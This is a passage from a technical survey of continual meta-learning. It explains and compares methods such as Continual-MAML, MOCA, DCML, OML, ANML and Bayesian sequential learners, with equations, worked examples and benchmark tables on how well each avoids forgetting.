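As a compromise, they also propose training on only the most recent $W$ tasks. In their quadratic model, the best $W$ depends on how the ideal weights move over time. If the weights stay within a bounded region, keeping every task is best. If they drift steadily in one direction, only the current task is useful. If they wander at random, the best window is finite. In a simulation of random wandering, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000.

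They claim only that retention isn't always best, not that it is generally harmful. They accept it as the standard where memory matters for its own sake, and note that fairness or worst-case performance may require a different objective. That exception covers the diagnostic system, and probably many other uses where a rare failure is serious. Average accuracy over a stream is a reasonable score for a film recommender, but it could hide a complete failure on a rare disease. Yap and colleagues plotted accuracy on each earlier dataset separately, which would reveal such a failure.

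### Continual-MAML

Caccia and colleagues also proposed a learner for OSAKA, Continual-MAML. It has two sets of weights. The slow weights $\phi$ are the MAML starting point, and the fast weights $\theta$ are the adapted version that makes the predictions. For each batch, the learner does the following:

1. Predict with the fast weights and compute their loss once the labels arrive.
2. Make a set of trial weights by adapting the slow weights to this batch, and compute their loss on it as well.
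3. If the loss of the fast weights exceeds that of the trial weights by less than a threshold $\gamma$, assume that the task is the same. Train the fast weights further on the batch and add the batch to a buffer.
4. Otherwise, assume that the task has changed. Adapt the slow weights to some of the buffered data, compute the loss on other buffered data and use it to update the slow weights. Then empty the buffer and make new fast weights by adapting the slow weights to the new batch.

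The trial weights help to separate a new task from a merely difficult batch, since a difficult batch will be hard for both sets of weights. The learner tests the trial weights on the examples they have just trained on, which favours them, and the threshold $\gamma$ has to allow for this. False alarms from a low threshold waste what the fast weights have learned, while a high threshold misses real changes, so the fast weights and the buffer mix two tasks. On Synbols at $\alpha=0.98$, a well-tuned threshold detected nearly every change with few false alarms.

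The learner multiplies the outer step size by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the loss after adaptation. If a task comes from a familiar distribution, the starting point already suits it, so the loss is low and the slow weights hardly move. A high loss suggests a new kind of task, so the weights move further.

Continual-MAML protects all the weights equally, and only on familiar tasks, whereas weight consolidation protects some weights more than others. When a new distribution arrives, the update can overwrite weights that an old distribution needs. The method relies on old tasks coming back, which provides some replay, and it could forget badly on a sequence like that of Yap and colleagues, where each dataset appears once.

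### MetaBGD

*Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* introduced an importance-based method that needs no task boundaries, called Bayesian gradient descent (2018). Like BOMVI, it gives each weight a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, but it updates both at every step:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_i], \qquad \sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i\left(\sqrt{1+e_i^2} - e_i\right), \qquad e_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}[g_i\epsilon_i]$$

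The learner samples weights $\mu_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, and averages the gradients $g_i$ computed at each sample. It scales each weight's update by $\sigma_i^2$, so weights with less uncertainty change more slowly. For the same gradient, a weight with $\sigma=0.01$ moves 1/25 as far as one with $\sigma=0.05$.

The second rule decides which weights become certain. If the loss has curvature $h$ in the direction of a weight, the gradient rises by $h\sigma$ for each unit of noise, so the average of $g\epsilon$ is $h\sigma$ and $e=\frac{1}{2}h\sigma^2$. When $e$ is small, the rule amounts to

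$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + h$$

Every batch thus adds its curvature to the precision of the weight. BOMLA makes the same addition only once per dataset.

He et al. applied Bayesian gradient descent to the starting point of MAML to get MetaBGD. In one test, five tasks used the same handwritten digits with differently shuffled labels, so a picture gave no clue to which task it came from. After training on all five in turn, ordinary networks could do only the last one, even after five gradient steps on a batch from an old task. MetaBGD recovered the old tasks within five such steps. In another test, the learner trained on ten Omniglot alphabets in turn, with 20 characters from each and one output layer for all 200. MetaBGD did about as well as Bayesian gradient descent with a separate output layer for each alphabet, a setup that needs the alphabet to be specified.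 With a single output layer, Bayesian gradient descent without meta-learning scored zero on every alphabet but the last.

These tests support the idea of "faster remembering", but they aren't few-shot tests. The learner adapted on a batch of up to 128 examples, and it returned only to tasks it had already trained on, not to new classes of the same kind.

As with weight consolidation, the precision grows as the stream gets longer, which makes the starting point harder to move. A larger $\eta$ counteracts this. In tests by He and colleagues, the best value was 1 for the digits but almost 16 for Omniglot.

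### Change-point detection with MOCA

Continual-MAML makes a yes-or-no decision about each batch. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, developed a method that keeps several possibilities open, called meta-learning via online changepoint analysis (MOCA). It maintains a probability for each possible run length $r$, the number of past examples that belong to the current task. For every $r$, it also keeps a version of the learner adapted to the last $r$ examples. A prediction averages over all of them:

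$$p(\hat{y}_t) = \sum_{r} b_t(r)\; p(\hat{y}_t \mid x_t, \text{last } r \text{ examples})$$

where $b_t(r)$ is the current probability of run length $r$. When the correct label arrives, MOCA multiplies each probability by how well that version predicted the label, and rescales them to add up to one. It then assumes that the task changes before the next example with a fixed probability, the hazard rate.

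Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 and MOCA assigned a probability of 1 to the old task having lasted until the previous example. It now assigns a 10% probability to a change. The next label had a probability of 0.02 under the version adapted to the old task and 0.2 under the unadapted version. The weights are therefore $0.9\times0.02=0.018$ for no change and $0.1\times0.2=0.020$ for a change, so the probability of a change rises to 53%. With a hazard rate of 0.01, the same label would raise it only to 9%, and MOCA would need more evidence to infer a change.

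All these calculations are differentiable, so the outer loop can train the detector and the few-shot learner together on a stream without marked task boundaries. If the base learner also models the inputs, MOCA can detect a change before it makes a prediction. Harrison and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour, size and rotation depended on the task. There were seven colours, so colour revealed about six in seven task changes.

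The experiments compared MOCA with learners that always adapted to the last 5, 10 or 50 examples, and with an oracle that knew when the task changed. On sine waves whose amplitude and phase changed at random, MOCA usually detected a change after one example and did nearly as well as the oracle at every rate of task change tested. On miniImageNet, grouped into five broad classes whose members changed with the task, it beat all the fixed-window learners. On a decision problem where few inputs revealed that the rewards had changed, it did no better than the fixed-window learners when changes were frequent.

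MOCA stops an old task's examples from contaminating the current task, but its starting point is fixed after meta-training, and the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It also assumes that each change brings a new task, so it can't reuse what it learned when an old task returns. Caccia and colleagues criticise it for relying on familiar distributions and a known set of labels. They also say, incorrectly, that the correct output for a given input stays fixed in MOCA's setting, but the output does change when the sine wave changes. They did not run MOCA on OSAKA.

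### Results on OSAKA

The table gives cumulative accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 runs. Plain MAML pre-trains and then freezes its starting point. The basic version of Continual-MAML has no pre-training, updates the slow weights at every step and uses neither surprise scaling nor continued adaptation.

| Method | Omniglot, α = 0.98 | Omniglot, 0.90 | Synbols, 0.98 | Synbols, 0.90 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.98 | Tiered-ImageNet, 0.90 |
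|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 72.7 | 22.1 | 64.0 | 26.6 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| MAML, frozen starting point | 84.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| MetaBGD | 91.1 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 46.8 |
| Continual-MAML, basic | 89.5 | 82.6 | 74.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 53.7 |
| Continual-MAML, full | 92.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 |

One caption in the paper mistakenly describes $\alpha=0.98$ as the less steady setting. It is the steadier one, because $\alpha$ is the probability that the task stays the same. Plain fine-tuning, which needs many steps to learn a task, does far better at 0.98 than at 0.90, where it is close to chance on Synbols.

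On Synbols at $\alpha=0.98$, the frozen MAML scored 90.3% on familiar alphabets but only 65.7% on the new alphabet and 37.9% on fonts, where guessing would give 25%. Full Continual-MAML scored 93.4%, 86.7% and 72.0% respectively. A version of MAML that adapted only its output layer did even worse on fonts than the frozen one, at 33.2%. This supports the claim of Caccia and colleagues that fixed lower layers, as in Javed and White's learner, can't handle a new kind of task.

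MetaBGD scored 14 points below full Continual-MAML, but it had no pre-training. The fairer comparison is with basic Continual-MAML, which also had none and scored 1.9 points higher than MetaBGD. Adding pre-training raised Continual-MAML from 74.4% to 78.4%, surprise scaling lowered it to 74.8%, and continued adaptation raised it to 86.3%. Continued adaptation helps mainly because the fast weights can learn from all the batches of the current task, about 50 on average, while MAML and MetaBGD adapt only to the latest batch. Most of the gain therefore came from having more examples of the current task and had little to do with protecting the starting point against forgetting.

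Surprise scaling did help on the other two streams, by 7.6 points on Tiered-ImageNet at $\alpha=0.98$. Comparing MetaBGD with basic Continual-MAML also isolates the effect of Bayesian gradient descent. Basic Continual-MAML, which doesn't use it, did better in five of the six columns. The exception was Omniglot at $\alpha=0.98$, where MetaBGD was 1.6 points ahead. Basic Continual-MAML also needed about 80% less compute, because MetaBGD computes five random gradients for each update.

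On Tiered-ImageNet at $\alpha=0.90$, the frozen MAML was the most accurate. Caccia and colleagues explain that the new photographs are fairly close to the pre-training ones, so updating the starting point helps little, while each missed change mixes gradients from different tasks. Consistent with this, Continual-MAML scored 59.7% without continued adaptation, within a point of MAML, but only 53.4% with it. The standard deviation between runs with continued adaptation was 6.4 points, so detection probably failed in some runs and not in others.

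Before the final runs, the researchers also tuned the thresholds and step sizes of all these learners on many trial streams of the same kind, built from the same datasets. A deployed system couldn't be tuned this way, because its future data isn't available in advance.

### How the distance from the starting point limits performance

Chen, Shui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Continual Meta-Learning*, worked out guarantees for a learner that carries a single starting point through a changing stream. They study the excess risk, the gap between the expected error of the adapted weights and that of the best possible weights for the task. For several methods of adaptation, including stochastic gradient descent, the excess risk is at most

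$$\kappa\left(a\beta + \frac{b\,\lVert\phi - w\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}{\beta} + \Delta\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the starting point, $w$ is the weights after adaptation, and $\beta$ controls how much the learner relies on the task's data. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the adaptation method. Both $\kappa$ and $\Delta$ shrink as the task supplies more examples. The meta-learner can estimate the bound from $w$ alone, without the task's data.

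Forgetting affects the bound through the distance $\lVert\phi-w\rVert$. If later training has moved the starting point away from a kind of task, this distance is larger when that kind returns. The best value of $\beta$ is $\sqrt{(b\lVert\phi-w\rVert^2+\varepsilon)/a}$, so a learner far from its target should rely more on the examples, just as the best $\rho$ in the one-weight model falls with distance. With this $\beta$ and a small $\varepsilon$, the main part of the bound is proportional to $\kappa\lVert\phi-w\rVert$. For gradient descent with many steps, $\kappa$ falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting twice the distance takes about four times as many examples.

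Within a task, $\beta$ sets the balance between the starting point and the new examples. Across tasks, the speed at which $\phi$ moves sets the balance between keeping the old starting point and finding one for the new distribution. A learner can handle the trade-off within tasks well and still fail at the one across tasks.

To measure the second, Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regret. Static regret, the measure used for Follow the Meta-Leader, compares the learner with the best single starting point for the whole stream. Dynamic regret compares it with the best starting point for each stretch of the stream in which the task distribution stays the same. In the earlier example, Follow the Meta-Leader had almost no static regret, but separate starting points for A and B would have cut the average loss from 1.68 to 0.40, so its dynamic regret was about 1.28 per task.

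Their main theorem limits the average excess risk over the stream by the sum of three terms:

- The part that would remain even with the best starting point for each stretch. It depends on how widely the tasks within a stretch are scattered and how many examples each one has.
- The cost of finding the best starting point within each stretch, which falls as stretches get longer.
- The cost of the shifts themselves. It grows with the path length $P$, roughly the total distance between the best settings for successive stretches.

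For gradient descent on a stream of $N$ stretches with $M$ tasks each, the bound is proportional to

$$\left(\bar{V} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M\sqrt{N}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average spread of tasks within a stretch, $K$ the number of adaptation steps and $m$ the number of examples per task. In the one-weight model, with centres at 0 and 4, tasks within each distribution have a spread of 1. If a learner treated A and B as one distribution, the spread would be $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.2$. That difference is the benefit of following the shifts. If the stream alternates between the two centres every 100 tasks for ten stretches, the second and third terms are only about 0.1 and 0.02. If it switches after every task for 1,000 tasks, they are 1 and 2, and following the shifts is no longer worthwhile.

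This version of the theorem assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Chen and colleagues also prove one for non-convex losses, but it applies to a different adaptation method, which draws weights at random. Like OSAKA's score, the bound covers performance on each task as it arrives, so forgetting a distribution that never returns adds nothing to it. The return of an earlier distribution adds to the path length like any other shift.

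### DCML: a learning rate that jumps at each shift

A learner that follows shifts needs to move its starting point quickly after a change and slowly once it has settled. Chen and colleagues built this into an algorithm they call Dynamic Continual Meta-Learning (DCML). After adapting to each task, it moves the starting point part of the way to the adapted weights:

$$\phi_{t+1} = (1-s_t)\,\phi_t + s_t\,w_t, \qquad s_t = \frac{2b\kappa\gamma_t}{\beta_t}$$

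The meta-learning rate $\gamma_t$ falls as $\gamma_0/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ counts the tasks since the last detected shift. When the algorithm detects a new shift, it raises $\gamma_t$ to a large value and the decay starts again.

If the share is $s=0.5/\sqrt{k}$, it falls to 0.05 after 100 tasks. If the distribution then changed without being detected, the starting point would take about 14 tasks to move halfway to the new centre. If the algorithm detected the change and reset the share to 0.5, one task would be enough. The large step also makes the starting point noisier, since it depends heavily on a single task, but this noise averages out as the share decays again.

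DCML also adjusts $\beta$ as it learns. If a task's adapted weights end up far from the starting point, $\beta$ rises, so the learner relies more on the data in the next task and moves its starting point less. This protects the starting point from a single odd task. It would also slow the learner's adjustment to a real shift, so the algorithm needs the jump in $\gamma$.

The algorithm stores only one starting point, so it needs much less memory than the mixtures that add a component for each new distribution, but it cannot restore an old starting point. When the drawn characters return after a long run of photographs, DCML has to relearn a starting point for them from the new tasks.

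### DCML's tests

Chen and colleagues ran DCML on altered versions of the Omniglot and Synbols streams. Every step brought a new task, and the task distribution changed with probability $p$. The learner adapted on five examples per class before it was scored on other examples of the same task, so it wasn't penalized for the first batch after a switch, and the scores can't be compared with those in the OSAKA table above. All the learners started from the same pre-trained MAML model.

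The first stream below had $p=0.4$ and the second had $p=0.2$. All figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Omniglot stream, overall | Omniglot | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBGD | 54.5 | 70.5 | 40.2 | 36.8 |
| MAML, frozen starting point | 83.8 | 99.3 | 75.4 | 61.0 |
| Continual-MAML | 85.9 | 98.1 | 83.8 | 64.2 |
| DCML, told of each shift | 86.5 | 97.4 | 85.7 | 65.9 |
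| DCML, fixed window | 86.9 | 97.2 | 86.8 | 66.7 |

| Method | Synbols stream, overall | Known alphabets | New alphabet | Fonts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaBGD | 29.9 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 27.5 |
| MAML, frozen starting point | 76.7 | 96.8 | 73.1 | 40.5 |
| Continual-MAML | 61.9 | 76.2 | 56.8 | 37.9 |
| DCML, told of each shift | 77.2 | 96.0 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| DCML, fixed window | 77.4 | 96.2 | 73.8 | 42.4 |

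The frozen MAML forgets nothing here because its starting point never changes. Its 99.3% on Omniglot is the baseline for measuring how much the other learners forget, and its scores on the new distributions show how well a good starting point does without any updates. On the Omniglot stream, DCML lost 2.1 points on the familiar characters but gained 11.4 on digits and 5.7 on clothing, which more than makes up for the loss. It leads Continual-MAML by only 1.0 point, about the same as the variation between runs.

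On Synbols, DCML mostly avoided damage and beat the frozen model by 0.7 points overall, but it barely learned the new kind of task, fonts, on which it scored 42.4%. Continual-MAML lost more than 20 points on the alphabets it already knew and was worse than the frozen model on all three kinds of task. Chen and colleagues suspect that scaling its updates by the loss makes it overfit when the tasks within a distribution are very diverse. Such tasks can produce a high loss without belonging to a new distribution, so the learner keeps moving its starting point for no lasting benefit.

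MetaBGD's failure is harder to explain. It lost 29 points on Omniglot and 65 on the known alphabets, which it could already handle before the stream began. Chen and colleagues say that Bayesian gradient descent hinders the learning of new knowledge, but a learner that only changed too slowly should have ended up close to the frozen MAML. One possible reason for the losses is that pre-training supplied MetaBGD's weights but no estimate of which ones mattered, so at first it could not tell which to protect. Its results also varied between runs by about 7 points in either direction.

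On these streams, detecting changes did not improve DCML's scores. The fixed-window version, which raises the learning rate at regular intervals, did at least as well as the version that was told of every shift. The interval was $1/p$, which averaged 2.5 tasks for the Omniglot stream and five for Synbols. With so little time between shifts, neither version could settle on a separate starting point for each distribution. In a simulation with two-dimensional points, knowing the true shifts helped when they were rare ($p$ below 0.1), and helped more when successive distributions overlapped less. An automatic detector in the same simulation noticed changes late, missed some, and did worse than the fixed window.

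## Training a learner in advance not to forget

Meta-continual learning mainly trains the learner beforehand, on practice sequences, whereas consolidation, replay and shift detection act while the training stream is running. The outer loop computes its loss on items from the whole practice sequence, so the loss is high if the learner has forgotten the first items by the end. The learner can then often learn a real sequence of new classes by plain gradient descent, without replay or a consolidation penalty.

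### Features that keep updates apart

In OML, Javed and White meta-learn the lower layers of a network, which compute the features and have weights $\theta$. Only a small prediction network on top, with weights $W$, learns during a sequence, and it takes one step per example:

$$W_j = W_{j-1} - \alpha\nabla_W\,\ell(W_{j-1},\theta;\,x_j,y_j)$$

After $k$ steps, the outer loop computes the loss of $W_k$ and $\theta$ on a sample from the whole sequence and uses it to update $\theta$. A MAML inner loop would take its steps on all $k$ examples together, so it would forget nothing during meta-training and the outer loop would get no signal about forgetting.

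It is easy to see why the features matter if the prediction network is a single linear layer, with output $W\cdot f(x)$ for features $f(x)$. A step on example $a$, where the error is $e$, changes the output for another example $b$ by

$$\alpha\, e\; f(a)\cdot f(b)$$

If the features of $a$ and $b$ don't overlap, learning $a$ doesn't change the answer for $b$. Overlap helps only when the two examples should get similar answers.

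OML learns features of this kind although its objective has no term for overlap. On Omniglot, an average image activates 3.8% of the 2,304 feature units, compared with 38% after ordinary pretraining. If the active units were chosen independently at random, two images would share about 3 active units with OML and about 330 with ordinary pretraining. Every OML unit is active for some image, so the sparseness wastes no capacity. A method that trains for sparseness directly, tuned to a similar level of sparseness, left 14% of its units permanently inactive.

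Javed and White used 963 Omniglot characters for meta-training and 660 for testing. Each practice sequence had 200 characters with five drawings each, or 1,000 steps. Passing gradients back through all of them takes too much compute, so they cut the sequence into stretches of five steps and added up the losses on the characters seen so far. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on new drawings after the learner has gone through 50 new characters in order, where random guessing would score 2%.

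| Learning method | Whole network learns | Frozen features, ordinary pretraining | Frozen features, OML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 5.1 | 18.7 | 64.4 |
| Replay, 200 stored examples | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
| MER, 200 stored examples | 54.9 | 62.8 | 76.0 |
| Plain gradient descent, shuffled stream | 54.0 | 54.3 | 75.1 |

Plain gradient descent with OML features did better than any of the other methods without them. It still forgot some of what it had learned, since shuffling the stream raised its accuracy by ten points. Part of OML's advantage comes from faster learning, because it beat ordinary pretraining by 21 points even on the shuffled stream. To isolate the effect on forgetting, Javed and White compared OML with a version whose inner loop used all the examples together, as in MAML. The two did about equally well on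 shuffled data, but OML did better on the ordered stream.

A learned starting point was not enough to prevent forgetting. When Javed and White let every layer change in the inner loop, as MAML does, the learner forgot much more than when some layers stayed fixed.

### A network that switches parts of another on and off

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati et al., 2020) kept OML's objective and changed the architecture. Its method, ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning algorithm), uses two networks. One makes the predictions, and the other, a gating network, takes the same image and scales each of the first network's features by a number between 0 and 1. A feature scaled to near zero has little effect on the prediction. It also has little effect on learning, because the gradient for an output weight is the error times the feature that feeds it. The gating network can therefore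 send different kinds of image to different parts of the prediction network.

Each inner loop practises only one link of the chain:

1. Copy the prediction network and reset the output weights for one character to random values, so that the character is new to the copy.
2. Take 20 gradient steps, one on each of 20 drawings of that character.
3. Compute the loss on those 20 drawings and on 64 random drawings from all the meta-training characters.
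4. Pass the gradient back through the 20 steps and update the starting weights of both networks.

Step 3 penalises the learner for getting worse at recognising any other character, so it can prepare for a long sequence without practising one. Beaulieu and colleagues repeated the procedure 20,000 times. They then trained only the output layer on up to 600 new characters, one after another, with 15 drawings of each, for up to 9,000 gradient steps. The table shows the percentage accuracy on five other drawings of each character after the last step.

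| Method | 600 characters in order | Accuracy lost, relative to a shuffled stream |
|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8 | 10 |
| OML, one layer learns | 44.2 | 27 |
| OML, two layers learn | 18.2 | 70 |

An ordinary network trained from scratch, or pretrained and then fine-tuned, lost 99% of its accuracy when the characters came in order.

The evidence that the gating network causes ANML's lead is weak. Javed and White later found an error in their OML code that had produced wrong outer gradients, and *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) reports that the corrected OML matches ANML. Training on the right objective probably accounts for most of the success of both methods. Sparseness is also an incomplete explanation, because ANML forgot less than OML in the original comparison even though its features were less sparse after gating (5.9% active, compared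 with 3.9% for OML on the same images).

*Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020) extends both designs from images to text. It uses the pretrained language model BERT as the prediction network and occasionally replays stored examples. Its version of ANML uses a second, frozen BERT for gating.

### Practising on sequences of tasks

Spigler (2019), in *Meta-learnt priors slow down catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, went back to a learned starting point with no frozen layers, but made the practice sequences out of whole few-shot tasks. His method, SeqFOMAML, adapts to $n$ tasks in a row and minimises

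$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L_i(\theta_n) + L_i(\theta_i)\right]$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after task $i$. The first term asks for good performance on every task at the end, and the second for good performance straight after learning it. Without the second term, the network did badly when it had only a few tasks behind it. SeqFOMAML drops MAML's second derivatives, because the chain of inner steps is $n$ times as long.

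Spigler tested the starting points on sequences of 100 Omniglot tasks, each with five new characters. All the tasks shared the same five outputs. He modelled accuracy on a task as chance plus an advantage that shrinks by a factor of $e$ every $\tau$ tasks.

| Tasks per practice sequence | $\tau$, in tasks | Tasks until the advantage halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MAML without second derivatives) | 5.8 | 4 |
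| 5 | 13.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 15.9 | 11 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 19 |
| 50 | 48.8 | 34 |

Learners that practice on more tasks remember for longer, but they still forget. Even with 50 practice tasks, only 13% of the advantage on the first task remains after 100 tasks, according to the fitted curve. Forgetting was much slower on miniImageNet, where $\tau$ was 92 after ordinary meta-training and 274 after practice on 20 tasks. Each miniImageNet task had its own output layer, so the shared outputs probably caused much of the forgetting in the Omniglot test.

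In 2023, Ruan van der Merwe and Herman Kamper extended MAML for systems to which users add new voice commands over time. They end each inner loop with a single gradient step on a set of stored recordings, one for each word learned so far. The outer loop therefore searches for initial weights from which that one step is enough to restore the old words. In their tests, the method beat OML at various numbers of words and of examples per word. Unlike OML, it has to store a recording of every word.

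### Making gradients agree

The formula for overlapping features is a special case of a more general one. For any network, a small gradient step on example $a$ changes the loss on example $b$ as follows:

$$L_b(\theta - \alpha g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \alpha\, g_a\cdot g_b$$

Here $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the two losses. Learning $a$ also helps with $b$ if the gradients point in similar directions, but causes forgetting of $b$ if they point in opposite directions. With $g_a=(3,1)$, $g_b=(-1,1)$ and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step on $a$ raises the loss on $b$ by about 0.2.

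Matthew Riemer and colleagues built their 2019 method, Meta-Experience Replay (MER), on this. Its objective subtracts the dot product from the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\left[L_a(\theta) + L_b(\theta) - \alpha\, g_a\cdot g_b\right]$$

Computing the dot product's gradient directly would require second derivatives. MER instead takes a series of steps on single examples, some new and some from a small store, then moves the weights only part of the way to where the series ended, which has approximately the same effect. Unlike OML, MER does its meta-learning on the stream itself, so it needs no practice sequences, but it has to store old data. The two approaches also combine well, reaching 76.0% in the table of Javed and White's results.

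*Lookahead Meta Learning for Continual Learning* (2020) introduced Look-ahead MAML (La-MAML), which also uses a small store of data. It learns a separate step size for each weight along with the weights themselves. The outer loop increases a weight's step size if its recent steps on new data lowered the loss on a mixture of new and stored data, and decreases it if they raised that loss. If the step size would fall below zero, La-MAML doesn't update the weight. Wang, Shen and colleagues used a very similar rule on their stream of ten datasets.

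Another approach is to learn the step sizes in advance. In *Meta Continual Learning* (2018), Risto Vuorio and colleagues trained a separate model to set each weight's update so that learning one task does little harm to performance on the previous one.

### Updates that cannot forget

One of Beaulieu and colleagues' measurements suggests a simpler approach. Using ANML's gated features, they classified each test drawing by a vote among the five most similar training drawings. This got 81.1% right, compared with 63.8% for the output layer that ANML trains by gradient descent. The vote has no weights to overwrite, but it requires storing the features of every training drawing.

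Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*, get rid of both the gradient steps and the growing store. Neural networks do the perception, and they stay frozen after meta-training. A simple statistical model does all the learning during the stream. In the general version, this model is a Gaussian over a vector $z$ of 512 numbers that sums up the sequence so far. For each example, a frozen network outputs a noisy observation $\hat{z}_t$ of the vector, along with a precision $P_t$ that determines how much weight the observation gets. For each of the 512 numbers, the Gaussian's precision $\Lambda$ and mean $\mu$ then change by

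$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} + P_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \frac{P_t}{\Lambda_t}\,(\hat{z}_t - \mu_{t-1})$$

At test time, a second frozen network answers questions with $z$ as an additional input.

Suppose $z$ is a single number that starts with mean 0 and precision 1. An observation of 4 with precision 3 moves the mean to 3 and the precision to 4. A second observation of 1 with precision 4 then moves the mean to 2 and the precision to 8. If the observations come in the reverse order, the mean moves to 0.8 and then to 2, and the precision again ends at 8. Learning item by item gives the same result as learning from all the items at once, so the order of training can't cause forgetting.

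BOMLA and elastic weight consolidation also start from Bayes' rule, but they apply it to the weights of a neural network, whose posterior they have to approximate. Lee and colleagues chose a simple model instead, citing a theorem from the 1930s. It states that only the exponential family of distributions, which includes the Gaussian, allows a summary of fixed size to keep all the information about the unknown quantity as the data grow.

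A prototypical network is a special case. If its embedding stays frozen, it needs only a running average of each class's embedded examples, which doesn't depend on their order. Son and colleagues group it with GeMCL, which keeps a full Gaussian for each class, and ALPaCA, a regression method that puts a Bayesian linear model on top of a network.

Because the order doesn't matter, meta-training can process a whole practice sequence in parallel, without computing second derivatives. On one graphics processor, meta-training for character recognition took 40 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for OML. For an image generator, it took 8 hours, compared with 5 days.

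A learner that doesn't forget still has limits. Its fixed-size summary can fill up. When Lee and colleagues gave the ALPaCA version 10 sine waves to learn, its loss was 0.001, but with 500 waves it was 0.228, slightly worse than an ordinary network trained on all the waves together. The quality of the frozen network also limits accuracy. The method had a 23.1% error rate when telling apart ten celebrities from ten photographs each, although it forgot nothing. Lee and colleagues also point out that a learner that ignores the order of its data can't benefit from a curriculum, in which later lessons build on earlier ones.

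### Learning the learning rule

Irie and colleagues leave the update rule itself to meta-learning. Their model reads a sequence of images and labels and rewrites its own weight matrices as it goes. From each input, a matrix $W$ computes an output and three further items, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a step size $\beta_t$. It uses these to change itself:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t)\,\mathrm{softmax}(k_t)^\top$$

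Here $\bar{v}_t$ is the matrix's current output for the key, $v_t$ is its output for the query, and $\sigma$ keeps the step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the stored response to the key towards $v_t$. In these layers, gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$, so $W_0$ has to encode the whole learning rule.

For two tasks, A and then B, the meta-training loss includes performance on A after learning A, on B after learning both, and on A after learning both. When Irie and colleagues left out the last term, the models learned to learn each task, but their accuracy on A dropped to about 20% after B, which is chance for five classes. This "in-context catastrophic forgetting", as they called it, appeared during meta-training when the model became able to learn tasks of the second kind. Apparently, gradient descent more easily finds a learning rule that overwrites old tasks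 than one that preserves them, so the outer loop has to penalise forgetting explicitly.

The methods were compared on handwritten digits, split into five pairs that arrive one after another. In the first test, the network chooses between the two digits in a pair, using the same two outputs for every pair. In the second, it chooses among all ten digits. None of the methods stores old examples. Accuracies are in per cent.

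| Method | Which of the pair (chance 50) | Which of ten digits (chance 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| OML, tuned | 73.6 | 34.2 |
| GeMCL | 63.8 | 79.0 |
| Irie and colleagues | 84.5 | 84.3 |

For the result in the last row, Irie and colleagues meta-trained on other images but used held-out digits from the test dataset to choose which version of the model to keep. When they made this choice using small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 instead, a comparable model's accuracy on the pairs was 75.2% rather than 84.3%. The meta-learned rule still beat most of the hand-made ones, but by a smaller margin.

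*Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, a more recent doctoral thesis (Babu, 2025), tests a network with memory cells in every layer. During the stream, the network stores what it learns in the activity of these cells, without changing its weights. It beat OML and ANML on Omniglot sequences of every length Babu tried. On a 20-task sequence, it averaged 93.2% over the first 19 tasks, against 91.8% for ANML. Babu left out the last task because ANML got only about 56% on it, which he attributes to momentum in ANML's training. Including that task would lower ANML's average to 90.0%. The network's lead over ANML on old tasks was therefore small, and ANML's greater weakness was in learning the newest task.

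### Sequences longer than the practice ones

Lee and colleagues meta-trained several learners on sequences of ten Chinese characters with ten drawings each, then tested them on up to 500 new characters. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Method | 10 characters | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML | 1.5 | 3.3 | 8.5 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 56.4 |
| Transformer that reads the examples | 0.4 | 51.0 | 80.4 | 90.3 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
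| Lee and colleagues (GeMCL version) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

The transformer, a sequence model that adapts without changing its weights, did very well at the length it had practised and broke down at twice that length. OML got worse gradually. Having more characters to choose from makes the problem harder for any learner, but the Bayesian update in the last row cannot forget, and its results suggest that this accounts for only a few points.

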